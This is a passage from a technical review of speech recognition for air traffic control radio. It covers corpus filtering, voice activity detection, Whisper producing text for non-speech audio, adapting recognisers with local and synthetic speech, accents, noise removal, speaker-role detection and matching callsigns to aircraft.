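Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues don't give the system's SNR cut-off or its minimum and maximum recording lengths, although they say that moderately noisy recordings stay in. A single SNR cut-off is hard to choose because average SNR varies widely between airports. English recordings averaged 15.4 dB at Bern and 14.2 dB at Prague, but only 4.1 dB at Brno and 3.1 dB at Sydney. If the estimates at each airport followed a bell curve, a new cut-off at 0 dB would remove about 4% of the Prague recordings and a third of those from Sydney.

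This spread was not obvious when the project had data only from Prague and Brno. Szöke and colleagues reported that 82% of that data was above 10 dB, and they did not expect the quality to change much worldwide. The antennas and receivers probably account for part of the difference, so a better antenna might recover more calls than adjusting the filter would.

Some segments contain both a controller and a pilot, so the software next compares the voices and divides the audio by speaker. A recogniser transcribes each part, and an English detector scores the transcript from 0 to 1. Recordings that score at least 0.5 count as English. The detector must handle mixed speech, because Czech controllers may greet a pilot in Czech and then give an instruction in English. When Szöke and colleagues labelled recordings to test it, they ignored greetings and relied mainly on the language used for numbers.

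The English detector had an equal error rate of about 4.4% on recordings from the Czech airports. This is the error rate at the threshold where the detector wrongly rejects the same share of English as it wrongly accepts of the other language. The rate rose to 13.5% on recordings from Keflavík in Iceland, where the detector was tested without any Icelandic training data.

The finished corpus may have the same problem. At Brisbane and Sydney, 13 of 260 hours scored below 0.5. Controllers there work in English, so much of this is probably English that was too noisy for the recogniser. At Brno, 611 of 1,499 hours scored below 0.5, and most of that is presumably Czech. Leaving out the low-scoring audio makes sense for an English dataset, but a system that warns of nearby traffic would miss real aircraft if it did the same.

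### Choosing the clearest audio for tests

People then transcribed a small part of the ATCO2 audio by hand, to provide a test set. This takes at least eight hours of work for each hour of speech, so the project ranked the recordings and sent the best ones to transcribers. Zuluaga-Gomez, Nigmatulina and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned in ATCO2*, give the formula:

Score = ln(SNR + e) + ln(speakers + e) + ln(speech length / audio length + e) + 3 × English score + 3 × word confidence + ln(words + e)

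Here e is about 2.718, and word confidence is the recogniser's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely its words are to be right. Raising the SNR from 5 to 20 dB adds about 1.1 points, as does raising the average confidence from 0.60 to 0.96. On February 9, 2022, the project selected about 0.6 hours of audio for transcription from 26 hours.

The formula therefore favours recordings that were already easy for an earlier recogniser. A new recogniser will probably score better on them than on everything the volunteers' receivers pick up. The test set is still not easy by ordinary standards, since Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues list its SNR as 15 dB or less.

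Word error rate covers only recordings that reach the recogniser, so it does not count words lost when the squelch or noise filter removes a transmission in live use. Live use also requires fast processing. The ATCO2 pipeline takes about 22 seconds to process an average five-second recording, which is acceptable for building a dataset but too slow for warning a pilot.

### Missed speech and false detections

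A voice activity detector typically divides the audio into frames of a few hundredths of a second and scores each one for how much it resembles speech. Frames that score above a threshold count as speech. The software then joins neighbouring speech frames into segments, drops very short ones and adds padding at each end of the rest. Simple detectors base the score on the energy of the sound, while others use neural networks trained on labelled recordings.

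Motlicek and colleagues compared seven detectors on 6.8 hours of air traffic radio. Three of them share a neural network trained for speech recognition in 18 languages and differ only in how they combine the results for each language. The table gives both kinds of error as a percentage of the total duration of speech:

| Detector | Missed speech | False detections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme recogniser | 15.5% | 4.6% | 20.1% |
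| WebRTC | 7.1% | 9.4% | 16.5% |
| Pyannote | 3.7% | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Energy-based | 6.2% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| 18 languages, majority vote | 6.8% | 4.3% | 11.1% |
| 18 languages, best single score | 5.2% | 4.9% | 10.1% |
| 18 languages, logistic regression | 3.6% | 6.1% | 9.7% |

For an hour of speech made up of 900 four-second transmissions, the phoneme recogniser would, at these rates, miss 558 seconds of speech and let through 166 seconds of noise. Pyannote would miss 133 seconds of speech and let through 364 seconds of noise. Switching to Pyannote would therefore recover 425 seconds of speech, equivalent to 106 transmissions, but let through 198 more seconds of noise.

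A better detector can reduce both false detections and missed speech, as the logistic regression version does compared with Pyannote. But there is still a tradeoff among the three versions of the same network. Majority voting gives fewer false detections than logistic regression but misses almost twice as much speech.

The total error weights a second of lost speech and a second of noise equally. Lost speech is usually much worse for flight safety, because later software may be able to reject the noise but cannot recover the speech. The missed time may also come from the edges of many transmissions rather than from whole ones. Motlicek and colleagues note that controllers say the callsign at the beginning and pilots say it at the end, so trimming either edge can damage it. A detector that misses 15.5% of a 4-second transmission loses about 0.6 seconds, enough to remove an airline's name or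 a couple of digits.

*V2TATC* configures the Silero speech detector to favour catching speech. It lowers the detection threshold from the default of 0.5 to 0.3, accepts speech as short as 50 milliseconds and adds 800 milliseconds of padding to each side. The padding helps keep callsigns from being cut off, but if a pilot replies half a second after the controller finishes, the padding around the instruction can include the start of the reply.

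The number of false detections also depends on how much silence reaches the detector. On a channel where people speak only a few percent of the time, a detector that receives the whole day's audio could mistake far more noise for speech, per hour of actual speech, than the table shows. A working squelch ahead of the detector would prevent most of these errors.

### Text that nobody spoke

False detections matter because Whisper often returns text for noise instead of a blank transcript. Part of Whisper works as a language model, predicting each word from the words before it as well as from the sound. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that when the sound provides little evidence, the model relies mainly on the preceding words and writes fluent text.

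Word error rate alone cannot measure the text a recognizer invents when no one is speaking, because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript of audio without speech is empty, so researchers can count any text as invented.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech, mostly everyday sounds with some artificial noise and silence. It produced text for 40.3% of them. The rate varied greatly with length. When they cut or extended 200 of the sounds, Whisper produced text for 52.1% of the 1-second versions, 11.6% of the 10-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second versions. The 1-second result suggests a problem for radio,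 where a click or a burst of noise can easily produce a clip of that length.

Zolkepli found a higher rate on quieter material. The same model wrote words for 26 of 42 clips (61.9%) of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room. The rate is 100% if a lone full stop counts as output.

Neither study used aviation radio, where the rates may be different and at least some recognisers would invent different phrases. In the test by Barański and colleagues, "thank you" made up a quarter of the invented phrases and "thanks for watching" another tenth, probably because Whisper learned from video subtitles. Software can safely delete "thanks for watching" from a tower transcript. A recogniser retrained on air traffic speech might instead invent a callsign or a clearance, which would be much harder to spot.

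Barański and colleagues tested several remedies on 80 speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly, after adding other sounds before or after the speech. They flagged repeated text and phrases from a list of known inventions:

| Remedy | Recordings with flagged text | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Deleting repeats and listed phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
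| Silero and deletion | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The WER can exceed 100% because it includes inserted words. The zeros for deletion are to be expected, since the method deletes exactly what the test flags. The list also leaves out "thank you", which people really do say, so the most common invented phrase stays in the transcript. The WER is the better guide, and it supports putting a good detector in front of the recogniser. It is less certain how well Silero would work on aviation radio, because Motlicek and colleagues did not include it in their comparison of detectors.

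Another approach is to retrain the recogniser on audio without speech, so that it learns to output nothing. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper retrained this way. It produced text for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech, which would be a serious fault on a frequency where a controller may assign heading "one one one".

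Zolkepli therefore added recordings of voices saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that the model would learn when to write them as well as when not to. Across 33 pairs of models that differed only in this addition, the recordings reduced invented words on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 1 of the 42 room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, though synthetic voices spoke the phrases in both training and testing. On real voice-free recordings chosen because they had already made a recogniser fail, it wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9% originally, so a system using it would still need a voice activity detector in front of it.

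## Turning degraded speech into words

After a detector finds a transmission, a speech recogniser transcribes it. Most researchers now take a general recogniser, usually Whisper, and train it further on air traffic recordings. Without this extra training, Whisper often has a word error rate (WER) above 60% on aviation radio.

### From sound to text

Whisper first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers giving the sound's energy at each moment and frequency. It takes a 25-millisecond slice every 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in 80 or 128 frequency bands, depending on the version. A four-second transmission becomes a grid with 400 columns. About a third of the bands lie above 3 kHz, where the radio channel carries almost none of the voice.

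A neural network called the encoder then processes all the columns together. For every 20 milliseconds of audio, it produces a list of numbers that describes the sound in the context of what comes before and after. The context helps with short consonants. If noise covers the burst at the start of "two", the encoder can still use the slight trace of the consonant in the vowel that follows.

A second network, the decoder, writes the text in small pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or groups of digits. It calculates the probability of each token from the encoder's output and from the text it has already written:

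P(text | sound) = P(w₁ | sound) × P(w₂ | w₁, sound) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, sound) × …

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the first three tokens. The software usually outputs the most probable token at each step, but it can also keep several candidate texts and choose between them at the end.

### How expectations help and mislead

Because each token depends on the earlier ones, the decoder learns which words tend to follow which. Older recognisers had separate models for sounds and for word order, which makes the effect easier to see. In the formula that Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues give, such a system looks for the words W that maximise

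P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first term measures how well the sound fits the words, and the second measures how likely the words are without the audio. Whisper combines both in one network but makes the same trade-off.

Air traffic control uses set phrases, so expectations about what will be said can help recover unclear words. Daytona Beach International Airport in Florida, for example, has a runway 25 right but no runway 29 right. If static covers part of "runway two five right", a recogniser that accounts for local traffic can still choose "five" over "nine".

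A heading offers much less protection, because almost any combination of digits up to 360 is possible. Suppose a controller says "heading two five zero" and the unclear middle digit fits "five" twice as well as "nine". If "two nine zero" was four times as common as "two five zero" in the training data, the odds favour "nine" by two to one, and the recogniser writes 290, a valid heading 40 degrees away from the right one. If the signal had been clearer and had favoured "five" by ten to one, the recogniser would have written 250.

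The recogniser's probabilities can help flag doubtful words, but in this example the recogniser would give the wrong digit a probability of about 67%. A controller who was equally unsure could ask the pilot to repeat the message.

Expectations do the most harm when an instruction is unusual. Landings on runway 33 were rare at Washington National before the 2025 collision, so a recogniser trained on that traffic would have been biased towards runway 1, which the helicopter crew probably expected.

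Park and Yang report that a recogniser trained on local recordings at Daytona Beach transcribed "cleared to land two five right" as "riddle and two five right", replacing the landing clearance with a word that pilots and controllers there say all day. "Riddle" is the callsign of training aircraft from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, next to the airport.

### Why scores from different tests cannot be ranked

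In the 2018 Airbus challenge, 22 teams transcribed mostly French-accented radio speech, and the best system had a word error rate (WER) of 7.62%, as Pellegrini and colleagues report. The leading teams trained separate models of sounds and word order, mostly with a vocabulary of about 2,200 words. In 2023, Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues trained a system of similar design on 2,500 hours of ATCO2 audio with machine-made transcripts. Its WER was 17.9% on a one-hour test set and 24.9% on the full four-hour set. With only 500 hours of training audio, the rates were 18.1% and 25.1%.

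The 2018 score is better than many from 2026 because the test closely resembled the training data. The Airbus organisers had shuffled recordings from one collection and divided them between training and testing. Some teams added outside recordings to their training data and gained nothing.

Test recordings also differ greatly in difficulty. Versions of Chung's speech language model had a WER of 1.18% on clean simulator speech and 16.70% on real Czech radio. *ATCCaps* reports that a single adapted Whisper model scored 14.85% on one set of real recordings and 20.02% on another.

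Even the same model can get very different scores on the same corpus. Bagat, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition*, measured a WER of 63.32% for the unadapted small version of Whisper on ATCO2, while Wee and colleagues measured 96.41%. *ASTRA* gives a WER of 16.74% on ATCO2 for WhisperATC, a family of Whisper models adapted to air traffic speech, while Wee and colleagues measured 37.62% for one of the models in that family.

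The researchers may have used different parts of ATCO2 and treated numbers differently. If the correct transcript is "two five right" and the recogniser writes "25 right", a strict comparison counts one substitution and one deletion in three words, a WER of 67%. Software can first convert both texts to the same format, but studies do this differently. Some of the improvement after adaptation may therefore come from the recogniser learning to write numbers as the transcribers do.

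In a doctoral thesis at Saarland University, Blatt (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on benchmark scores instead of the robustness that real systems need. The most useful comparisons keep the test recordings and scoring fixed and change only the training or the audio processing, and they still show large gains from adaptation. In *When Words Fail*, a thesis from Rowan University, training on air traffic recordings cut Whisper's word error rate from 55.2% to 6.8%.

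### The Daytona Beach experiment

Park and Yang's 2026 study shows how much a recogniser can gain from a small amount of local speech. They extracted 963 transmissions, totalling only 58.7 minutes, from ten half-hour periods of Daytona Beach tower radio, and people transcribed and checked them. They used 673 transmissions for training, 145 to choose the best version of the model during training, and 145 for the final test.

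The recogniser, Whisper large-v3, has about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, called weights. Park and Yang left the original weights unchanged and trained a small correction to some of them, a method called low-rank adaptation. If W is one table of weights, the adapted version is

W + (α / r) × BA

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. Park and Yang used r = 16. For a table of 1,280 by 1,280 weights, this means training 40,960 numbers instead of about 1.6 million.

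They also generated synthetic transmissions. Templates combined typical instructions with local runways, taxiways and callsigns, and Google's text-to-speech voices read the results aloud. Software then applied one of seven levels of radio distortion and noise. The table gives the WER and the share of operational fields that came through correctly:

| Training data | WER | Fields recovered |
|---|---|---|
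| None | 66.84% | 49.2% |
| 673 real transmissions | 26.09% | 65.9% |
| 673 real, 288 synthetic (30%) | 21.88% | 68.6% |
| 673 real, 673 synthetic (50%) | 24.23% | 67.1% |
| 673 real, 1,570 synthetic (70%) | 24.23% | 67.1% |

About 41 minutes of real local recordings lowered the word error rate (WER) by 40.75 percentage points, and the best synthetic mixture lowered it by another 4.21. The gain in recovered fields is smaller, but it is the safer measure of adaptation because field scoring counts "25R" and "two five right" as the same runway.

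The synthetic speech reduced wrong and extra words but not missing ones. In 1,828 words of test speech, the 30% mixture reduced wrong words from 312 to 254 and extra words from 70 to 50, while missing words went from 95 to 96. One would expect this if the synthetic examples mainly taught the recogniser which words are likely, since they cannot restore a word that the radio channel has removed.

Park and Yang then repeated the comparison to see whether the synthetic gain was reliable. They used five different seeds, which are numbers that control random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The models trained only on real speech averaged 24.44%, and those with 30% synthetic speech averaged 23.57%. The gain had shrunk to 0.875 points and appeared in only three of the five pairs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 2.6 points, so the true benefit could be zero.

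The first comparison had looked much more certain, with a p-value below 0.001. But that test compared only two particular trained models across the test transmissions, so it could not show whether the difference would remain after retraining. The repeated runs also used a revised procedure, so chance in the first runs may not explain the whole change in results.

The evidence that 30% is the best share of synthetic speech is weaker still, because Park and Yang did only one training run each for the 50% and 70% mixtures. They also kept the version of each model that did best on the validation recordings. By that point, the 30% model had gone through its training data almost six times, and the other two models between two and three times. Its advantage may come partly from training on the real recordings more often.

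### Lower WER without better callsigns

In the original runs, the 30% mixture did not improve every field:

| Field | Real speech only | With 30% synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Full callsign | 79 of 133 | 76 of 133 |
| Heading | 17 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Runway | 61 of 74 | 66 of 74 |
| Instruction type | 59 of 96 | 66 of 96 |
| All nine fields | 386 of 586 | 402 of 586 |

Losing three callsigns and one heading is too little to show that synthetic speech did harm, and the overall improvement in fields was not statistically significant either. But the recogniser clearly made fewer word errors without getting more callsigns right. An airport has only a few runways, and the synthetic transmissions repeated their names many times. Callsigns vary much more, and one wrong digit makes the whole callsign wrong.

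Even the model with the lowest WER got only 57% of full callsigns right. It replaced or missed 19% of words, so if errors fell at random, it would get a four-word callsign right about 43% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that errors cluster in difficult transmissions, which would make it easier for a system to detect a bad transcript and set it aside.

The results may also somewhat overstate how well the recogniser performs. Park and Yang divided the recordings by transmission, so a controller's instruction could be in the training data and the pilot's readback of it in the test. A test on recordings from a different day would better measure how well the recogniser handles new traffic. All the recordings come from one airport, Daytona Beach, and a recogniser adapted to it would probably do worse elsewhere.

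### Training with simulated radio noise

Park and Yang also changed one part of the synthetic speech at a time, keeping the number of synthetic transmissions at 288:

| Synthetic speech | WER |
|---|---|
| Full version | 21.88% |
| More standard phrasing | 22.53% |
| Fewer voices and speaking styles | 25.11% |
| Clean audio without radio effects | 25.66% |
| Radio effects without strong masking and interference | 28.99% |

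Masking here means noise that covers parts of words. Removing the strong masking and interference raised WER by 7.11 points, the largest change in the experiment. The difference was greatest on hard transmissions, with strong masking lowering WER by 15.7 points on the 24 recordings where the model trained only on real speech had a WER above 50%. Strong masking made almost no difference on the 16 recordings that the real-only model had transcribed perfectly.

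This suggests that a recogniser learns to handle damaged speech by training on it. But more damage did not always help. Completely clean audio did better than audio with mild radio effects, which did worse than using no synthetic speech at all. Each result comes from a single training run, so repeating the experiment could change the ranking.

Bagat and colleagues provide stronger evidence that radio effects matter, at least when there is no real speech to train on. When they adapted the small version of Whisper using only clean synthetic speech, its WER on ATCO2 was 53.88%. Limiting the synthetic speech to the frequency range of the real recordings and adding background noise from those recordings cut WER to 33.77%.

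Real speech was still better. Training on 72 minutes of real recordings gave a WER of 22.69%, and the best combination of real and synthetic speech lowered it to 21.64%. This gain of about one point is close to the average in Park and Yang's repeated runs. For an airport with no transcribed recordings, transcribing an hour of local radio therefore seems more useful than generating a large amount of synthetic speech.

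One kind of synthetic speech was nearly as good for training as real speech. Bagat and colleagues made it by changing the speakers' voices in real recordings while keeping the words and much of the delivery. Training on this audio alone gave a word error rate of 24.18%. The method cannot replace transcribed recordings because it needs them as input.

Developers also apply radio effects directly to real recordings during training. *Hyperparameters*, a published recipe for adapting Whisper, limits the audio to 300–3,400 Hz in 75% of cases and adds noise in 40%. When Wee and colleagues tried similar effects, their smaller model did best with them and their larger model did best without them.

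### Accents

Wee and colleagues, who work for the Singapore air force, adapted Whisper with 37 hours of air traffic speech in Southeast Asian accents. They then tested it on their own recordings, on ATCO2 and on ATCOSIM, a set of simulator recordings with German, Swiss and French accents:

| Small version of Whisper | Southeast Asian | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 122.55% | 96.41% | 91.06% |
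| Adapted to ATCO2 | 70.39% | 42.52% | 54.32% |
| Adapted to Southeast Asian speech | 9.82% | 57.35% | 51.11% |

The locally trained model recognised local speech extremely well but got more than half the words wrong on the other two sets. An airline pilot may fly through several regions in a day, so a recogniser for the cockpit would need much broader training than one for a single control tower.

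Accent's share of the gain is harder to determine because the local recordings also had their own place names, phrases and background noise, and the model learned all of these together. The model trained on Southeast Asian speech did slightly better on ATCOSIM's European accents than the model trained on ATCO2, which would be unexpected if accent were the main factor. It may have done better because it had far more training data.

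Bagat and colleagues tested accent more directly by changing it with software. When they added speech with a variety of non-native accents to the real recordings, WER fell from 22.69% to 22.16%. When they instead added speech converted to a native accent, WER rose to 25.92%. This supports training on varied accents, although the software may have distorted the speech in other ways. The comparison is not quite even, because adding accents was so hard that they discarded about 35% of the resulting audio as unreliable.

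### Pilots and controllers

In the Airbus challenge, the best system had a WER of 10.5% for pilots and 5.5% for controllers. Pellegrini and colleagues think accent explains much of the difference. Most of the controllers were native French speakers, and French-accented English was the most common accent in the training data, while the pilots came from many countries. Cockpit noise probably contributed as well.

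The same system did better on women's voices than on men's, with error rates of 5.5% and 8.2%. This probably doesn't mean that women's voices are easier to recognize in general, because 78% of the recordings of women were of controllers.

Controllers are sometimes harder to transcribe than pilots. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *ROSE*, found this in recordings from control centres in China. The equipment there combined the controller's voice with a copy that came back from the radio station 10 to 200 milliseconds later, and the resulting echo made the controller's speech harder to transcribe. The difference between the two groups therefore depends partly on where the system picks up the sound.

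An error rate averaged over pilots and controllers, such as the 7.62% from the Airbus challenge, would probably underestimate the errors at a non-towered airport, where only pilots speak.

### How much noise raises the error rate

Studies of air traffic speech rarely measure how WER changes with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), but researchers have done this for medical speech. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) added hospital noise to 500 recordings of mock medical consultations and transcribed them with four recognisers. They used a version of WER that ignores differences in how numbers and units are written.

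Whisper large-v3's error rate rose from 6.54% with faint background noise, at an SNR of 50 dB, to 8.82% with louder noise, at 10 dB. A steady hiss did more damage, raising the rate by up to 9.72 percentage points over the original recordings. The other recognisers performed better in noise, and the best, designed for Indian medical speech, had an error rate of 4.22% at 10 dB.

These increases are small compared with the error rates of unadapted recognisers on aviation radio. ATCO2 recordings from Prague have an average signal-to-noise ratio above 10 dB, so background noise alone probably does not explain why Whisper does so badly on this kind of speech. Fast delivery, unfamiliar words and the narrow audio band probably matter too. Adaptation can help with all of these, which is consistent with the large gains from less than an hour of local training data.

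### Noise removal before recognition

It seems natural to clean up a noisy recording before transcribing it. In most direct tests, however, this made recognition worse.

Chondhekar and colleagues ran a noise-removal program called MetricGAN+ on all their recordings. The error rate rose in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition. For Whisper at 10 dB, it went from 8.82% to 25.83%. Even on recordings with no added noise, error rates rose by 1.32 to 3.19 points.

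Modern recognisers have already learned from large amounts of noisy speech. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, much of it from imperfect recordings. Noise removal can remove faint consonants and leave distortions the recogniser has never encountered. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) discusses earlier research in which noise removal sometimes helped recognition and sometimes hurt it. In one case, it cut WER by more than 30% on a standard test of noisy speech.

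Yu and colleagues tested the idea on air traffic recordings. They wanted to remove the echo from controllers' speech, and they tried existing methods as well as ROSE, a program they had designed for this purpose. They measured errors in Chinese characters and English letters instead of words, so the rates are not comparable with WER. Deep Speech 2 and wav2vec 2.0 are two different recognisers:

| Processing | Deep Speech 2 | wav2vec 2.0 |
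|---|---|---|
| None | 4.66% | 2.81% |
| Wiener filter | 10.62% | 7.12% |
| MetricGAN+ | 7.98% | 2.89% |
| SE-Conformer | 4.28% | 2.74% |
| ROSE | 3.50% | 2.42% |
| Original speech without echo | 2.25% | 1.37% |

A Wiener filter, a traditional method that turns down the frequencies where noise dominates, more than doubled the errors. Yu and colleagues tried 17 versions of existing methods, and 16 made Deep Speech 2 less accurate. ROSE improved both recognisers, and it removed about half of the extra errors that the echo had caused for Deep Speech 2.

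Most noise-removal programs learn to make speech sound clean. Yu and colleagues also trained theirs, ROSE, to preserve the sound features that recognisers use. Without this part of the training, the error rate with Deep Speech 2 increased from 3.50% to 4.29%.

ROSE needed matching recordings with and without the echo, which the control centres' equipment could supply. Such pairs would be much harder to collect for pilots, because cockpit noise enters the microphone with the voice. ROSE's success with echo therefore does not show that a similar program would help with a pilot's voice over a noisy radio.

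Wee and colleagues removed noise from their training recordings and still reached a WER of 9.82%. This is consistent with the other results, because a recogniser can learn to handle the distortions that noise removal introduces if its training audio contains them. But they did not report how the same model performed without noise removal, so it is unclear whether it helped.

The same processing can also affect people and recognisers differently. In Yu and colleagues' study, 45 air traffic experts rated how well they could understand a sample of ten instructions. MetricGAN+ raised the average rating slightly, from 3.41 to 3.51 out of 4, but increased both recognisers' errors. A system could therefore play the cleaned audio to people and send the original to the recogniser.

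## Identifying which aircraft spoke

Even a correctly transcribed instruction, such as "descend flight level seven zero", is useless until the system identifies which aircraft it is for. Assigning it to the wrong aircraft is worse. Suppose a controller clears Lufthansa 782 to descend, but the system records the clearance for Swiss 2689, which is flying level nearby. Conflict prediction software would then include a descent for the Swiss aircraft and leave out the Lufthansa one. If the system had marked the aircraft as "unknown", the software could at least have allowed for either one descending.

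To identify which aircraft spoke, the system must determine whether the speaker is a pilot or a controller and match the spoken callsign to a particular aircraft. The speaker's role matters because pilots usually say their own aircraft's callsign, while controllers say the callsign of the aircraft they are addressing. On a CTAF only pilots speak, so the system only has to match the callsign.

### Pilot or controller

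Where the controller's push-to-talk log is missing, the position of the callsign is a useful clue to who is speaking, since controllers usually say it first and pilots last. Khalil, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *An Automatic Speaker Clustering Pipeline for the Air Traffic Communication Domain*, trained BERT, a language model that can classify text, to tell the two roles apart from a transcript. They scored it with

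F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For pilots, precision is the share of transmissions labelled "pilot" that really came from pilots, and recall is the share of pilots' transmissions that received the label. The table averages the scores for the two roles:

| Test recordings | WER of automatic transcripts | F1, human transcripts | F1, automatic transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDC-ATCC (US airports) | 13.5% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
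| ATCO2 | 25.7% | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The classifier did somewhat better on pilots' calls than a coin toss, which would score about 0.5. It mistook 337 of about 1,350 for controllers' calls, compared with only 118 when it used human transcripts.

Transcription errors seem to be the main reason the classifier's score fell sharply on ATCO2. Its training data included other LDC-ATCC recordings, but its score on LDC-ATCC depended little on them. When Khalil and colleagues trained it on Czech recordings alone, its F1 on LDC-ATCC fell only from 0.87 to 0.80.

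A system can also use the sound of the voice and the radio noise behind it. Blatt, Krishnan and Klakow (2024), in *Joint vs Sequential Speaker-Role Detection and Automatic Speech Recognition for Air-traffic Control*, compared three designs on recordings that each contained both a pilot and a controller. One separated the voices before transcription, another assigned roles to the words afterwards, and a joint model wrote the words and role markers together. The table gives the share of ATCO2 words assigned to the wrong role, using one of the two recognisers they tried:

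| Design | Trained on ATCO2 | Trained on other recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Voices first | 27.4% | 38.0% |
| Words first | 11.4% | 37.4% |
| Joint | 6.5% | 39.1% |

The joint model's advantage disappeared on unfamiliar recordings. On LDC-ATCC, a joint model trained on other data got the role wrong for 57.9% of words, which is worse than chance. Yet it put about 89% of the role markers in the right place, so it often detected the change of speaker but swapped the two roles.

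A joint model that had learned from internet streams improved a lot on LDC-ATCC after training on 50 recordings from that dataset. It then got fewer than 20% of the words there wrong, but it became less accurate on the streams. Blatt and colleagues ran this experiment only once.

Chung's speech language model identified the role correctly in 96.60% of cases. This was an easier test, because each clip contained only one role and the training and test clips came from the same Czech collection. Chung also left out transmissions of fewer than four words, which are probably the hardest because either a pilot or a controller could say "roger" or "stand by".

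### One aircraft with several names

Matching a radio call to an aircraft takes more than comparing text. Sangeetha and colleagues give the example of one aircraft called "N123AB", "Cessna 23AB" or "Skyhawk". "N123AB" matches the aircraft's ADS-B identity exactly. For "Cessna 23AB", the software must check the manufacturer and the last four characters of the registration. "Skyhawk" contains no part of the registration, so the software must check the aircraft's model.

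Sangeetha and colleagues look up each nearby aircraft's registration in the FAA's aircraft register. They then give a language model each aircraft's registration, maker, model, and distance and direction from the airport. If one Skyhawk is three miles east and another is five miles north, the model can tell from the position which pilot is calling when it hears "Skyhawk three miles east". If the pilot gives no position, it could be either aircraft. The instructions let the model answer "Unknown". It identified the speaker correctly in 94.8% of the calls they tested.

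For airline callsigns, radar and ADS-B give a code such as DLH5KX, which a controller may pronounce "lufthansa five kilo x-ray" or "hansa five kilo x-ray". The software has to write out every likely spoken form of each code before it can compare those forms with the speech.

### Biasing the recogniser

One way to use the list is to make the recogniser favour the callsigns of aircraft in the area. Nigmatulina, Braun and colleagues (2021) did this in *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication*, using a recogniser that scores each possible word sequence by its probability and chooses the most probable one.

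The recogniser gives each possible word sequence a score and chooses the lowest. For each transmission, the software takes the callsigns on the radar at that moment, writes out their spoken forms and lowers the score of any sequence that contains one. In one case the recogniser had written "ryanair four bye bye". Suppose this scored 12 and "ryanair four tango mike" scored 14. If RYR4TM is on the radar and the reduction is 4, the second sequence's score drops to 10 and the recogniser chooses it. The software can apply the reduction before the recogniser starts searching, or afterwards to the alternatives the recogniser has kept.

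Using both methods raised the share of fully correct callsigns from 41.3% to 69.7% on 472 noisy transmissions from LiveATC streams. The list typically contained 29 callsigns. When the researchers used the known answer to reduce the list to the correct callsign, the share rose to 74.6%, so the other callsigns had lowered it by about five points.

### Choosing from the list afterwards

The alternative is to find the callsign in the finished transcript and match it to the nearest entry on the list. The usual measure of nearness is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. AAL779 is at distance 1 from AAL1779 because inserting one digit turns the first into the second.

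Nigmatulina, Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *A two-step approach to leverage contextual data*, compared this method with biasing. They counted a callsign as correct only if the system produced the aircraft's complete code, even if the speaker had shortened the name:

| Method | LiveATC | Prague | Vienna | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 42.8% | 64.4% | 48.4% | 35.2% |
| Biasing the recogniser | 53.1% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 37.1% |
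| Choosing afterwards | 88.4% | 95.0% | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| Both | 88.5% | 94.8% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
| Human transcript, no list | 89.7% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 67.4% |
| Human transcript and list | 89.3% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 94.0% |

Choosing a callsign from the list after transcription worked far better than biasing the recogniser, probably largely because it completes shortened callsigns. Even a perfect transcript gave the full code for only 59.6% of the Vienna callsigns. If a pilot says "six lima yankee", biasing can help the recogniser transcribe those words, but only choosing from the list can supply the airline. LiveATC is an exception because the software that finds callsigns in transcripts had been trained on LiveATC data.

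Longer lists also make the choice harder. The typical list had 5 callsigns in Prague and 50 in London, so a random pick would be right a fifth of the time in Prague but only a fiftieth of the time in London.

Matching callsigns against a list of aircraft still depends on the recogniser's transcript. Lutz, Chatterji and Idris applied this method to 600 transmissions to aircraft approaching Los Angeles in *Characterization of Response Times based on Voice Communication and Traffic Surveillance Data*, searching only among aircraft within 150 nautical miles and 20 minutes of the call. The system's callsigns agreed with the transcripts 99.8% of the time, but a pilot who listened to the recordings found that only 83.4% were right. Almost all the wrong callsigns were due to errors in the transcripts.

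### Matching the sound directly

A system can also compare audio with a callsign without transcribing the audio. *ATCCaps* provides 202.94 hours of speech from ATCO2 for this approach, divided into 170,385 transmissions with 922 different callsigns. Software kept a training or validation recording only if it lasted at least a second, had a signal-to-noise ratio above 10 dB and contained a callsign that the software could match to a valid entry. Only 2 to 7% of each month's audio met these criteria.

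*ATCCaps* trained a model to judge whether a recording matched a written callsign. The test used recordings with human transcripts, pairing half with the correct callsign and half with a callsign from another recording. The model was 88.5% accurate, or 89.1% when its training data also included descriptions written by a language model. On a separate Czech collection, accuracy was about 76% with or without those descriptions.

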